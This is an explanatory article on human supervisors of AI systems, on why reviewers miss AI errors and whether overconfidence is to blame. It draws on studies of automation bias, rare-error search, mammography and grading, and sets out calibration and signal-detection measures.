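# Overconfident human supervisors and missed AI errors

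## What does a human supervisor of an AI do, and what is overconfidence?

In human supervision of AI, a person, called the supervisor or reviewer, approves, corrects, rates or monitors what an AI system produces or does. Health companies, carmakers, software firms and AI developers all use it, mostly because they know their systems make mistakes and expect a person to catch them. A missed error is an AI mistake that the supervisor lets through, and the detection rate is the share of the AI's errors that the supervisor catches. Supervisors can also do harm by changing an output that was right, which is called a false correction.

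Overconfidence is confidence higher than the facts justify. The word covers several different beliefs, which can affect a supervisor's work in different ways. Supervisors who are sure they will spot any mistake have little reason to look hard, so they will probably miss more errors. At least one other kind of overconfidence should make a supervisor catch more errors, though it also has a drawback.

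### Four supervisory jobs

A supervisor's simplest job is to approve outputs one by one. In October 2026 the Utah company Nolla Health announced a state-authorised pilot in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two licensed physicians independently review and approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before the patient receives it. The AI then prescribes directly, and a physician reviews each case afterwards, at least weekly, until the pilot reaches 500 patients. In the last stage, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. To move up a stage, the company needs the state's written approval, no serious adverse events and 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians. Agreement is an imperfect measure because it includes wrong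 prescriptions that the physicians approve.

A supervisor who monitors a running system has no finished output to judge. Tesla's FSD Supervised, a driver assistance system, steers and brakes while the driver watches. According to RDW's *explanation of European type approval Tesla with provisional validity in the Netherlands*, a notice from the Dutch vehicle authority, the driver remains responsible throughout. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be ready to take it back at once. Sensors track the driver's eyes and hands, and the car gives warnings when attention drops. A driver who repeatedly stops paying attention loses the use of the system for a while. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* puts the system's use at nearly 40,000 cars and about 24 million kilometres by mid-2026, in the Netherlands alone. The sensors can establish that the driver is looking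 at the road, but not that the driver would notice the car misjudging a junction.

Some supervisors never meet the people their decisions affect, because their verdicts are used to train AI models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers from AI models, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and the developer then trains the AI to score well with the reward model. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of this kind, released by the chipmaker NVIDIA, with over 40,000 samples and more than 6,400 raters. Each rater saw two answers to the same prompt and chose a score from "much better" for one to "much better" for the other, or declared neither valid, and wrote a sentence or two of justification. Raters could search the internet but could not use a language model. Three to five people rated each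 sample. The team kept the three ratings closest to each other and discarded the sample if those still differed too much. This filters out careless ratings, but if every rater overlooks the same mistake, their ratings agree and the reward model learns to favour the answer that contains it.

The newest of the four jobs is approving an agent's work, where one verdict covers a long chain of decisions. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent takes a programming task, writes the code and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change into a project. GitHub's help page *Review output from Copilot* tells users to check the pull request thoroughly before merging. Where a project requires approvals, the approval of the person who asked Copilot for the work does not count, so somebody else has to approve it. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot's own review feature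 submit an approval that counts towards the requirement, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. Where they switch it on, part of the human job is deciding which files still need a human reader.

### Missed errors and false corrections

Knowing what the supervisor would have decided alone helps show where missed errors come from. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) considers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows a disease. A clinician judges the case, sees the AI's answer, and then makes a final decision. Each of these three answers can be right (1) or wrong (0), which gives eight combinations.

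| Code | First human judgment | AI output | Final decision | Name of the pattern | What happened to the AI's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | detrimental reliance | **missed error** |
| 001 | wrong | wrong | right | beneficial under-reliance | error caught |
| 010 | wrong | right | wrong | detrimental self-reliance | **false correction** |
| 011 | wrong | right | right | beneficial over-reliance | right output accepted |
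| 100 | right | wrong | wrong | detrimental over-reliance | **missed error** |
| 101 | right | wrong | right | beneficial self-reliance | error caught |
| 110 | right | right | wrong | detrimental under-reliance | **false correction** |
| 111 | right | right | right | beneficial reliance | right output accepted |

The two kinds of missed error, 100 and 000, have little in common. In 100, the supervisor had the right answer and gave it up. Campagner and colleagues associate this with automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. In 000, the supervisor and the AI made the same mistake, so no disagreement prompted a second look. Campagner and colleagues associate this with complacency, which means checking a system less than its actual reliability warrants. Willingness to disagree with the AI helps with 100, but only a check that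 goes beyond the supervisor's first opinion can help with 000.

The names in the table can be confusing. "Beneficial over-reliance", for example, describes a supervisor who was wrong and benefited from accepting a correct answer. It is simpler to use "over-reliance" only for accepting wrong output (000 and 100) and "under-reliance" only for rejecting correct output (010 and 110).

If each code stands for its share of all cases, subtracting the AI's accuracy from the accuracy of the final decisions makes most of the terms cancel:

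final accuracy − AI accuracy = (001 + 101) − (010 + 110)

The supervisor improves on the AI working alone only if caught errors outnumber false corrections. The detection rate alone is not enough to determine this. A supervisor who reversed every output would have a detection rate of 100%, but with a good AI would introduce far more errors than they caught.

When more than two answers are possible, 000 also includes the physician who rejects the AI's wrong cream and prescribes a different wrong one. That physician detected the error but failed to repair it, which is different from missing it. Also, the first human judgment exists only if somebody asks for it before showing the AI's answer. A reviewer who opens the AI's output straight away never forms one, so the eight rows shrink to four, and 000 and 100 look the same in a log of approvals.

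Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, draws another distinction that applies across the table, between errors of omission and errors of commission. An omission error happens when a person fails to notice a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. A commission error happens when a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid, either without checking it against other information or despite information that contradicts it. Skitka's participants flew simulated flights, keeping a marker on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map, and an automated aid posted messages telling them what to do. If a gauge went into the red, no message appeared, and the participant did nothing, that was an omission error. If the participant followed an instruction that the gauges contradicted, that was a commission error. The gauges were always right, and participants knew it, so they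 could have avoided either error by glancing at the gauges.

A driver supervising an automated car has many chances to make an omission error, such as failing to brake when the car does not slow for a cyclist. Someone approving prescriptions can easily make a commission error by signing off on a wrong recommendation. A code reviewer can make both kinds. They may approve a faulty line written by an agent, or they may not notice that the agent built a payment form without handling declined cards, since every line they read may be correct.

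### Three forms of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three things that psychologists had long called overconfidence. Overestimation is thinking one's own performance was better than it was. For example, a reviewer might believe she caught nine of the ten errors in a batch when she caught six. Overplacement is wrongly thinking oneself better than others. She might believe she is the best checker on the team when half the team catches more errors than she does. Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. She might be 90% sure that between two and four errors remain in each batch when the true number falls outside that range half the time.

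These need not go together, and Moore and Healy's theory gives a reason why they often pull apart. People know their own performance imperfectly, and other people's even less well. A sensible guess is therefore a compromise between what one expected beforehand and what one has seen since, and the guess about others stays closer to the expectation. Suppose the reviewer expected everyone to catch seven errors out of ten. The batch turns out to be hard, and she and her colleagues catch three each. She might guess five for herself and six for them. She has overestimated herself and at the same time placed herself below her colleagues. In an easy batch, where everyone catches nine, she might guess eight for herself and seven and a half for the others, which is underestimation combined with overplacement. So a survey that asks reviewers to rank themselves against colleagues can give the opposite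 answer to one that asks how many errors they caught. (The best-known claim in this area, the disputed Dunning-Kruger effect, concerns how much low performers overrate themselves.)

Researchers usually measure confidence by asking people, item by item, how sure they are of being right. Moore and Healy also describe a flaw in this method. A reviewer who is too sure about a single item is both overestimating her performance and overstating the precision of her knowledge, so researchers can't tell the two apart. Asking about a set of items ("how many of these twenty did you get right?") helps to separate them.

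### Calibration and resolution

Recording a reviewer's confidence in each judgment is still useful because it allows us to measure calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of judgments that are right. Of the judgments a well-calibrated reviewer makes at 80% confidence, about 80% are right. Resolution is how well confidence separates right judgments from wrong ones. Two imaginary reviewers each make ten judgments and get seven right.

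| | Confidence in the seven right judgments | Confidence in the three wrong judgments | Average confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 70% each | 70% each | 70% | 70% |
| Reviewer B | 95% each | 85% each | 92% | 70% |

Reviewer A is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution. Reviewer B is overconfident by 22 percentage points on average and was wrong every time they reported 85% confidence. Yet B's resolution is perfect, because B was less confident in every wrong judgment than in every right one.

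B is more useful than A for catching errors. If a manager told B to recheck every judgment with confidence below 90%, B would recheck three, all of them wrong. A doesn't know which three are wrong and would have to recheck all ten. But A's calibration does give fair warning that about three are wrong, so somebody knows a recheck is worthwhile, whereas B might never start one without being told to.

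Campagner and colleagues link resolution, which they call metacognitive sensitivity, to the ability to override an AI at the right moments. One standard measure of it is the area under the Type 2 ROC curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct judgment was made with more confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A scores 0.5, which is no better than chance, and B scores 1. Campagner and colleagues add that a high score does not guarantee good overriding, which also depends on how the work combines the human's judgment with the AI's.

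### Confidence in what?

A supervisor's confidence can be about at least three things. Skill confidence is how well people think they would do the task without the AI. Checking confidence is how well they think they can spot the AI's errors. Trust in the AI is how reliable they think it is. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed knowledge workers about all three in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025). *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) builds on that survey to argue that the effect of confidence should depend on which kind it is.

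Not all researchers distinguish the same kinds of confidence. *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (2023) groups confidence in one's own expertise and confidence in one's ability to evaluate output under "self-confidence", but separates both from confidence in the system and confidence in writing prompts. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) uses a questionnaire that asks people how good they are at planning events, which measures skill confidence, and how good generative AI is at planning events, which measures trust. It also asks how good they are at working with generative AI. This question comes closest to measuring checking confidence, but someone could answer "very good" because they write clever prompts.

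The three beliefs can be wrong in different directions because each concerns a different fact. Skill confidence is about a person's accuracy when working alone, checking confidence is about the detection rate, and trust is about the AI's accuracy. People also learn about these facts in different ways. A dermatologist sees patients come back and finds out whether her own treatments worked. She may never learn of the errors she misses in the AI's prescriptions, so nothing corrects an inflated view of her checking. The AI may also have improved since she last formed an opinion of it. She could easily judge her own skill about right, greatly overestimate her checking and underestimate the AI.

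Each belief leads to a different prediction. Take skill confidence and trust together, and suppose that on a yes-or-no question the supervisor is right with probability *p* and the AI with probability *q*, independently of each other. When they disagree, exactly one is right, and the odds that it is the supervisor are *p*(1 − *q*) to *q*(1 − *p*), which favour her only if *p* is greater than *q*. A sensible supervisor therefore sides with whichever she believes to be more accurate.

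Now suppose she is actually right 70% of the time and the AI 85%. If she knows this, and knows nothing else about the case, she defers at every disagreement and misses all 150 of the AI's errors in 1,000 cases. If she believes she is right 90% of the time, she overrides the AI at every disagreement instead. She then catches 105 of the 150 errors but makes 255 false corrections. Her detection rate rises from zero to 70%, while the accuracy of the final decisions falls from 85% to 70%. Inflated confidence in her own skill should therefore lead to fewer missed errors and more false corrections. Inflated trust in the AI should have the opposite effect. If she also believed the AI was right 95% of the time, she would go back to deferring, even though she still overestimated her own skill. To catch errors without the false corrections, she would need enough resolution to override the AI only in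 the cases where she is likely to be right.

Checking confidence affects the reviewer earlier, when she decides how closely to look. A reviewer who thinks she would catch any error reads faster, stops sooner and sees no need for a second opinion. Too much checking confidence therefore predicts more missed errors, including those of type 000, where only a closer look could have helped. This prediction may not always hold, because a reviewer with very little checking confidence may decide that checking is pointless and approve everything. In that case missed errors would be most common at the two extremes, and a study that looked only for a straight-line relationship could find none.

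## Why do supervisors miss AI errors, and how often?

Supervisors miss many AI errors for reasons unrelated to how good they think they are. They have other work to do, their minds wander, the errors are rare, and many people accept a machine's answer even when the evidence against it is in front of them. This happens to modest people too, so anyone who blames overconfidence has to show that it makes supervisors miss more errors. In medical studies alone, clinicians have let through anywhere from about 14% to 80% of an AI's errors, depending on the task, the AI and their experience.

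### Divided attention

Researchers used to study complacency and automation bias separately. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on both and argued that they overlap because attention is central to each. Complacency appears when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. For example, a pharmacist might pack orders while an AI screens prescriptions for dangerous combinations. Everybody notices the backlog if she stops packing, but on most days nothing happens if she stops checking the AI, so her attention drifts to the packing. Automation bias had seemed different because it looked like a shortcut in decision-making, but Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that it depends on similar lapses of attention.

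They found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not cure complacency, and training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. The findings leave open whether better training could reduce it. Their model attributes both problems to a mix of the person, the situation and the automation, so overconfidence could contribute, but even a supervisor who judges her own ability accurately can be too busy to check the AI's work.

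A supervisor with a second task may also be right to check a very reliable AI only occasionally, even though she will still miss errors. A missed error therefore doesn't prove that a supervisor was complacent, and it is even weaker evidence that she overestimated herself.

### Rare errors

People often miss what they are searching for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first measured it in a visual search task. When they cut the share of trials with a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites other laboratory studies that found miss rates of 40% or more at a prevalence of 10% or below. Targets can be much rarer in real supervisory work. In North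 American breast screening, there are three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

People appear to miss rare targets because they want more evidence before reporting one, rather than because they get worse at seeing them. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity, which is how well people can tell targets from other things. It shifted the criterion, which is how much evidence they want before they report a target, by about 1.8 standard deviations. That is a very large effect, although the biggest shifts came from small studies and publication bias may have inflated the average. Professional radiologists and baggage screeners did not differ reliably from novices.

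A worked example shows how a stricter criterion can be both reasonable and dangerous. A reviewer reads 10,000 AI outputs, 100 of them wrong. Every output looks more or less suspicious to her. Suspicion follows a bell curve among the right outputs and another among the wrong ones, and the average wrong output is *d* = 3 standard deviations more suspicious than the average right one. If a share *p* of outputs is wrong, she makes the fewest mistakes overall by flagging anything that exceeds the average right output by

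*d*/2 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)/*d*

standard deviations. That comes to 1.5 when half the outputs are wrong, and to about 3.03 when 1% are.

| | Threshold suited to a 50% error rate | Threshold suited to a 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Missed errors, out of 100 | 7 | 51 |
| False corrections, out of 9,900 | 661 | 12 |
| All mistakes | 668 | 63 |

The supervisor is equally able to spot errors in both columns. With the stricter threshold she makes a tenth as many mistakes but misses half the AI's errors. That is a good choice if a missed error and a false correction are equally harmful, but not if the missed errors are cancers. Knowing how rarely the AI is wrong is enough to lead her to this threshold, even if she doesn't overestimate her own ability.

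This suggests that supervisors will catch a smaller share of an AI's errors as it improves, though the total number they miss can still fall. At the rates Wolfe and colleagues measured, a person reviewing 1,000 outputs would miss 35 of 500 errors if half the outputs were wrong, and 3 of 10 if 1% were. But the experiments mostly used letters, scans and images of baggage, so it is uncertain how large the effect is for people reviewing code or legal text.

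Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people were told after every trial whether they had been right, probably because they learned from a long run of "correct, nothing there" how rare targets are. Supervisors seldom get such prompt feedback, so laboratory figures may overstate the problem for them. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and broaden their idea of what counts as a target as targets become scarce. A reviewer who did that would make more false corrections.

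Attention may also lapse during a long wait for a target. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people searched for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. People whose minds had wandered missed more targets, and once the researchers accounted for this, rarity explained little more. They still concluded that rarity probably has some direct effect, because the statistical models fitted almost equally well with and without that effect.

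This result is compatible with a shift in criterion. But Dewis and colleagues gave no feedback, and the shift tends to be smaller without it, so mind wandering could explain more of the result. They also measured mind wandering rather than inducing it, so tiredness or boredom may have caused both the mind wandering and the poor searching. None of these search experiments measured how good people thought they were at finding targets, so they don't show whether overconfident searchers miss more.

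### Deference to an AI's grade

Errors are hard to notice when they are rare or when the supervisor's attention is divided. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested what happens when the error is easy to see. The researchers showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10 and a list marking each of the five answers as correct or incorrect. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. For the others, one was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers also randomly varied whether teachers were told that the suggested grade came from a colleague or from an AI. Each teacher then gave a grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

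Teachers corrected harsh grade suggestions less when they came from the AI than when they came from a colleague. Their grades were on average 1.59 points from the fair grade with the AI's suggestion and 1.39 points with a colleague's. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened this gap by 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the human label. They found no significant difference for lenient suggestions, but the margin of error was wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh suggestions.

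The error that remained when the suggested grade was labeled as a colleague's matters as much as the 22%. The suggestion was 3 points off and the teachers had the answer key, yet their final grades were still 1.4 points from the fair grade when the colleague's mark was too harsh and about 1.9 points away when it was too lenient. Some teachers may have had their own reasons for not following the key. Still, most of the uncorrected error had nothing to do with AI, since people stay close to a number they have already been given.

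Relative to how much they corrected a colleague's harsh grades, teachers corrected the AI's least if they were under 51, had a master's degree or doctorate, taught humanities, or rated their own technological literacy highly. The literacy question was about technology in general rather than confidence in grading or checking, and nobody compared the answers with the teachers' actual abilities, so a high rating doesn't establish overconfidence. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about comparing the groups because the uncertainty ranges for some of them overlap.

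Megalokonomou explained the teachers' response to a harsh AI in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The evidence for this is shaky. In a statistical analysis of possible causes, the grader's perceived ability accounted for 73% of the label's effect on harsh grades. Yet teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague even when it was harsh, though by a smaller margin than when it was lenient. They also gave these ratings after choosing their own grade, so the ratings may partly justify that choice. The teachers' average willingness to let an AI grade was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5, so general scepticism about AI evidently does not guarantee that somebody will correct a particular mistake.

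### Mammograms

Studies in medicine have found larger effects. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

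| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists made fewer errors when the AI was wrong, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow suggestions that exaggerated the danger. The researchers asked about trust in the AI and confidence in the ratings, but the table shows only what the radiologists did, and they could have done the same without being overconfident in either. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, warns against applying the percentages to clinics, because the AI was simulated. The study also compared correct and incorrect AI advice, not reading with and without AI, so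 the radiologists may have made some of the same errors alone.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared how the same readers performed with and without AI. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. The AI had missed 14 of the cancers. The median reader found 71% of these alone and 39% with the AI. So for every 100 cancers the AI missed, readers would have missed roughly 29 anyway, and using the AI led them to miss another 32.

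The readers did slightly better with the AI on the 14 healthy cases it had flagged by mistake, correctly clearing 39% of them against 21% alone. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a radiology news report, describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a false alarm unaided and only two did with the AI. The AI had put three marks on that image, all with low scores, which the readers may have taken as reassurance. Readers can judge a visible mark and reject it, but they have no mark to question when the AI misses a cancer. The exact figures are not very reliable because this was a small pilot study and the readings with AI always came second. Two-thirds of the cases had cancer, far more than in real screening.

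Eye-tracking cameras showed slightly fewer fixations per second on the cancers the AI had missed (0.44, against 0.47 without AI). The same narrowing of attention can also help. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, and their detection of cancer improved overall. Focusing this way saves time when the AI marks the right place, but it makes a cancer easier to miss when the AI marks nothing.

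*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of routine practice in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, the mistake led to unnecessary drugs.

### The dominance trap

Supervisors can reject good AI advice as well as miss AI errors. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight, and that showing them the predictions did not improve their performance on average.

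Campagner and colleagues provide counts that show both at once. They applied their eight patterns of right and wrong answers to seven clinical data sets. The last three columns below are calculated from those counts.

| Data set | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | AI errors missed | Missed errors where the clinician's first answer was also wrong | Right AI outputs overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
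| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 34% | 80% | 20% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71% | 93% | 17% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 51% | 83% | 16% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 61% | 88% | 10% |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 37% | 56% | 10% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 77% | 73% | 80% | 58% | 68% | 5% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 14% | 44% | 11% |

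In the first four data sets, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and clinicians using the AI did worse than the AI alone. Campagner and colleagues call this the dominance trap. They suggest that a strong AI leads people to rely on it too much, which discourages them from correcting it.

Their own counts don't fit that explanation well. In the four trap data sets, clinicians who started with the right answer switched to the AI's wrong one only 9–15% of the time. In the colitis and colorectal data, where the combination worked, they did so 22% and 36% of the time. The problem in the trap data sets was that clinicians stuck to their own answers in the wrong cases. In the knee data, the AI was right in 56% of the disagreements in which one side was right, and in 54% of those where clinicians overruled it, so they were hardly better than chance at choosing when to overrule. In the colorectal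 data, the corresponding figures were 42% and 21%, so clinicians chose well. The comparison is weakened by the fact that all four trap data sets used a simulated AI, while the colorectal and X-ray studies used real ones.

In 80–93% of the missed errors in the trap data sets, the clinician's first answer had also been wrong, so the miss did not involve deference to the AI. Telling these clinicians to trust the AI less would therefore have prevented few of their missed errors and might have led them to overturn even more right answers. The share of misses involving deference may be low partly because clinicians had to answer before seeing the AI's answer, which probably makes them less inclined to give way.

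Clinicians might overrule an accurate AI in the wrong cases because they overestimate their own skill, because they underrate the AI, or because they cannot tell which cases it got wrong. Any of these could produce the same counts, which do not include any measure of what the clinicians believed.

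## How can one test whether overconfidence causes missed errors?

A study of overconfidence has to measure what supervisors believe as well as what they catch. One measure of overconfidence is the share of the AI's errors that supervisors say they catch, minus the share they actually catch. A correlation between this gap and missed errors does not by itself show that overconfidence causes the misses. Supervisors with the biggest gap will almost always miss the most, even if confidence has no effect, because the detection rate is used to calculate both numbers.

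### Subtracting the detection rate

Suppose two reviewers each check a batch containing ten errors, and both say they caught 80% of them. One caught nine, which makes that reviewer underconfident by 10 percentage points, and the other caught five, which makes her overconfident by 30. The overconfident reviewer missed more errors, but confidence can't explain the difference, because both reviewers were equally confident and she counts as overconfident only because she missed more.

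The same thing happens in large samples. Let *C* be a reviewer's checking confidence, expressed as the share of errors she thinks she catches, and *A* her detection rate. Her overconfidence is *C* − *A* and her share of missed errors is 1 − *A*. Across reviewers, the covariance of the two (how far they rise and fall together) is

Cov(*C* − *A*, 1 − *A*) = Var(*A*) − Cov(*C*, *A*)

If confidence is unrelated to detection, the last term is zero. This leaves Var(*A*), the variance of the detection rates, which is positive whenever some reviewers catch more errors than others. If confidence also varies as much as detection does, the correlation between overconfidence and missed errors is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Most psychologists would consider that a high correlation, but random confidence scores could produce it.

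The method can even get the direction wrong. If more confident reviewers are somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.3 between *C* and *A*, then confidence goes with fewer missed errors, yet overconfidence still correlates with missed errors at 0.59. *Thinking without knowing* tested 118 people on blackjack strategy and measured their skill confidence on each item. They were 80.1% confident on average and right 62.0% of the time, and the more confident people did slightly better (a correlation of 0.30). From the published averages and spreads, one can calculate that overconfidence would likewise correlate with wrong answers, at about 0.72. The study avoided this mistake by holding the percentage of correct answers constant when relating confidence to its outcomes.

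### Reviewers of equal skill

Researchers can remove part of the problem by using two batches, one to measure overconfidence and another to count missed errors. Otherwise a reviewer who was unlucky in a single batch looks both more overconfident and more prone to missing errors. If luck accounts for half the variance in detection rates, a second batch cuts the spurious correlation from 0.71 to about 0.35. It doesn't fall to zero because a poor checker is a poor checker in both batches. (The same subtraction, along with regression to the mean, complicates the evidence for the Dunning-Kruger effect.)

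What matters is whether the more confident of two equally skilled reviewers misses more errors. A researcher can estimate this with a regression:

missed errors = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × confidence + *b*₂ × skill

Here *b*₁ is the difference in missed errors associated with a difference in confidence at the same level of skill. Humberg, Dufner and colleagues developed a test of this kind in *Enhanced versus simply positive*, for research on people who think too well of themselves. The test attributes an effect to the gap between self-view and reality only if self-view and reality have opposite effects on the outcome. Skill surely reduces missed errors, so for supervisors the test is whether *b*₁ is positive. Fiedler objected in 2021 that the method misleads when one predictor changes the apparent effect of the other. Humberg and colleagues deny this in *The true role that suppressor effects play in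 condition-based regression analysis*.

The regression's accuracy depends on how well skill is measured. Suppose confidence has no effect on missed errors but correlates at 0.3 with true skill, and half the variance in the skill test is luck. The regression then removes only about half of the bias from that correlation. Confident reviewers seem to miss fewer errors than equally skilled colleagues, because their confidence partly reflects skill that the test did not capture. This bias could hide a real but modest harm from overconfidence. If less skilled reviewers were the more confident ones, the bias would reverse and harmless confidence would look harmful.

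Longer tests are more reliable, but they need to be much longer. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between people. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula, in which making a test *k* times as long changes its reliability from *ρ* to *kρ*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*). Raising reliability from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore takes nine times as many items, so a test with ten errors would need ninety. Peh and colleagues, who work for an institute that is developing a commercial test of AI skills, add that people's scores depend heavily on which tasks they get.

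Another approach is to make the test so hard that skill hardly matters. Binnendyk and Pennycook (2024), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, ask people to identify objects in fuzzy images, so that differences in confidence mostly don't reflect differences in performance. But someone who is overconfident about fuzzy images may not be overconfident about legal contracts. Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, found mixed evidence that overconfidence is a stable trait, and more consistent evidence that it varies with the situation. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, found a "core overconfidence" that stays stable over long periods. Even if they are right, measuring a general tendency is a poor substitute for asking reviewers about the checking they actually do.

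If overconfidence makes reviewers check carelessly, it would probably lower their scores on even a better skill test. Comparing them with people who have the same scores would then hide the effect of overconfidence. Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring skill under conditions that make everyone check thoroughly, or avoid it by assigning confidence at random.

### A well-calibrated reviewer who misses 40% of errors

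It also matters what reviewers are asked to rate their confidence in, because a reviewer can be well calibrated about her approvals and still miss many errors. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them faulty. A reviewer catches 30 of the faulty outputs and never rejects a correct one. She approves the remaining 970, of which 950 (97.9%) are correct. If she is 98% sure of each approval, she is almost perfectly calibrated, yet she has missed 20 of the 50 errors, or 40%.

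The supervisor is highly confident in her approvals mainly because the AI is usually right. A colleague who approved all 1,000 outputs without reading them would be right 95% of the time. If he said he was 95% sure of each, he would be well calibrated too, even though his detection rate would be zero.

If someone asked the first reviewer what share of the AI's errors she catches and she again answered 98%, she would be overconfident by 38 points. She may well give that answer if she confuses the share of her approvals that are correct with the share of errors she catches. Researchers who ask only about individual approvals could conclude that she is not overconfident.

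Her confidence in individual approvals would be more useful if it were lower for the 20 errors she missed, because she could then recheck the approvals she was least sure of. *I know that I know* gives reason to doubt that it would be lower. According to the paper, people are more confident when they correctly report a target than when they report one by mistake, but less confident when they correctly report no target than when they miss one. Supervisors with the same tendency would find few of their missed errors by rechecking their least confident approvals. The paper isn't about AI supervision, so someone would have to test this on reviewers.

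### Sensitivity and the threshold for objecting

A reviewer can miss an error because she couldn't tell the faulty output from a good one, or because she had doubts but not enough to object. Signal detection theory, the model behind the earlier example of rare errors, separates these two causes.

To apply it, researchers need two numbers. The hit rate *H* is simply the detection rate. The false-alarm rate *F* is the share of right outputs to which the reviewer objects. Then

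*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z*(*x*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *x* of the area below it, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, *d*′, is the distance in standard deviations between the bell curves for right and faulty outputs. The criterion, *c*, is the threshold measured from the midpoint between them. A high *c* means that the reviewer needs strong evidence before she objects.

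| | Errors caught | Right outputs objected to | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60% | 1% | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Ben | 60% | 10% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Chloe | 79% | 4% | 2.6 | 0.5 |

These three reviewers are imaginary. Anna and Ben miss the same share of errors, but Anna is much better at telling good AI output from bad. She could match Chloe's results just by objecting more readily, but Ben would need to know more or look harder.

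The formulas fail if a reviewer never makes a false correction, because *z*(0) is minus infinity. Peh and colleagues recommend adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. The reviewer who caught 30 of 50 errors without a false correction then has an *H* of 30.5/51 and an *F* of 0.5/951, which give a *d*′ of about 3.5 and a *c* of about 1.5. She is very good at telling faulty outputs from correct ones, and her 20 missed errors come from a high threshold.

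The earlier example treated a missed error and a false correction as equally harmful. Peh and colleagues allow for different stakes. They give the best threshold as a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the evidence should be if the output is faulty than if it is right before the reviewer objects:

(share of right outputs / share of faulty outputs) × (what a false correction costs / what a missed error costs)

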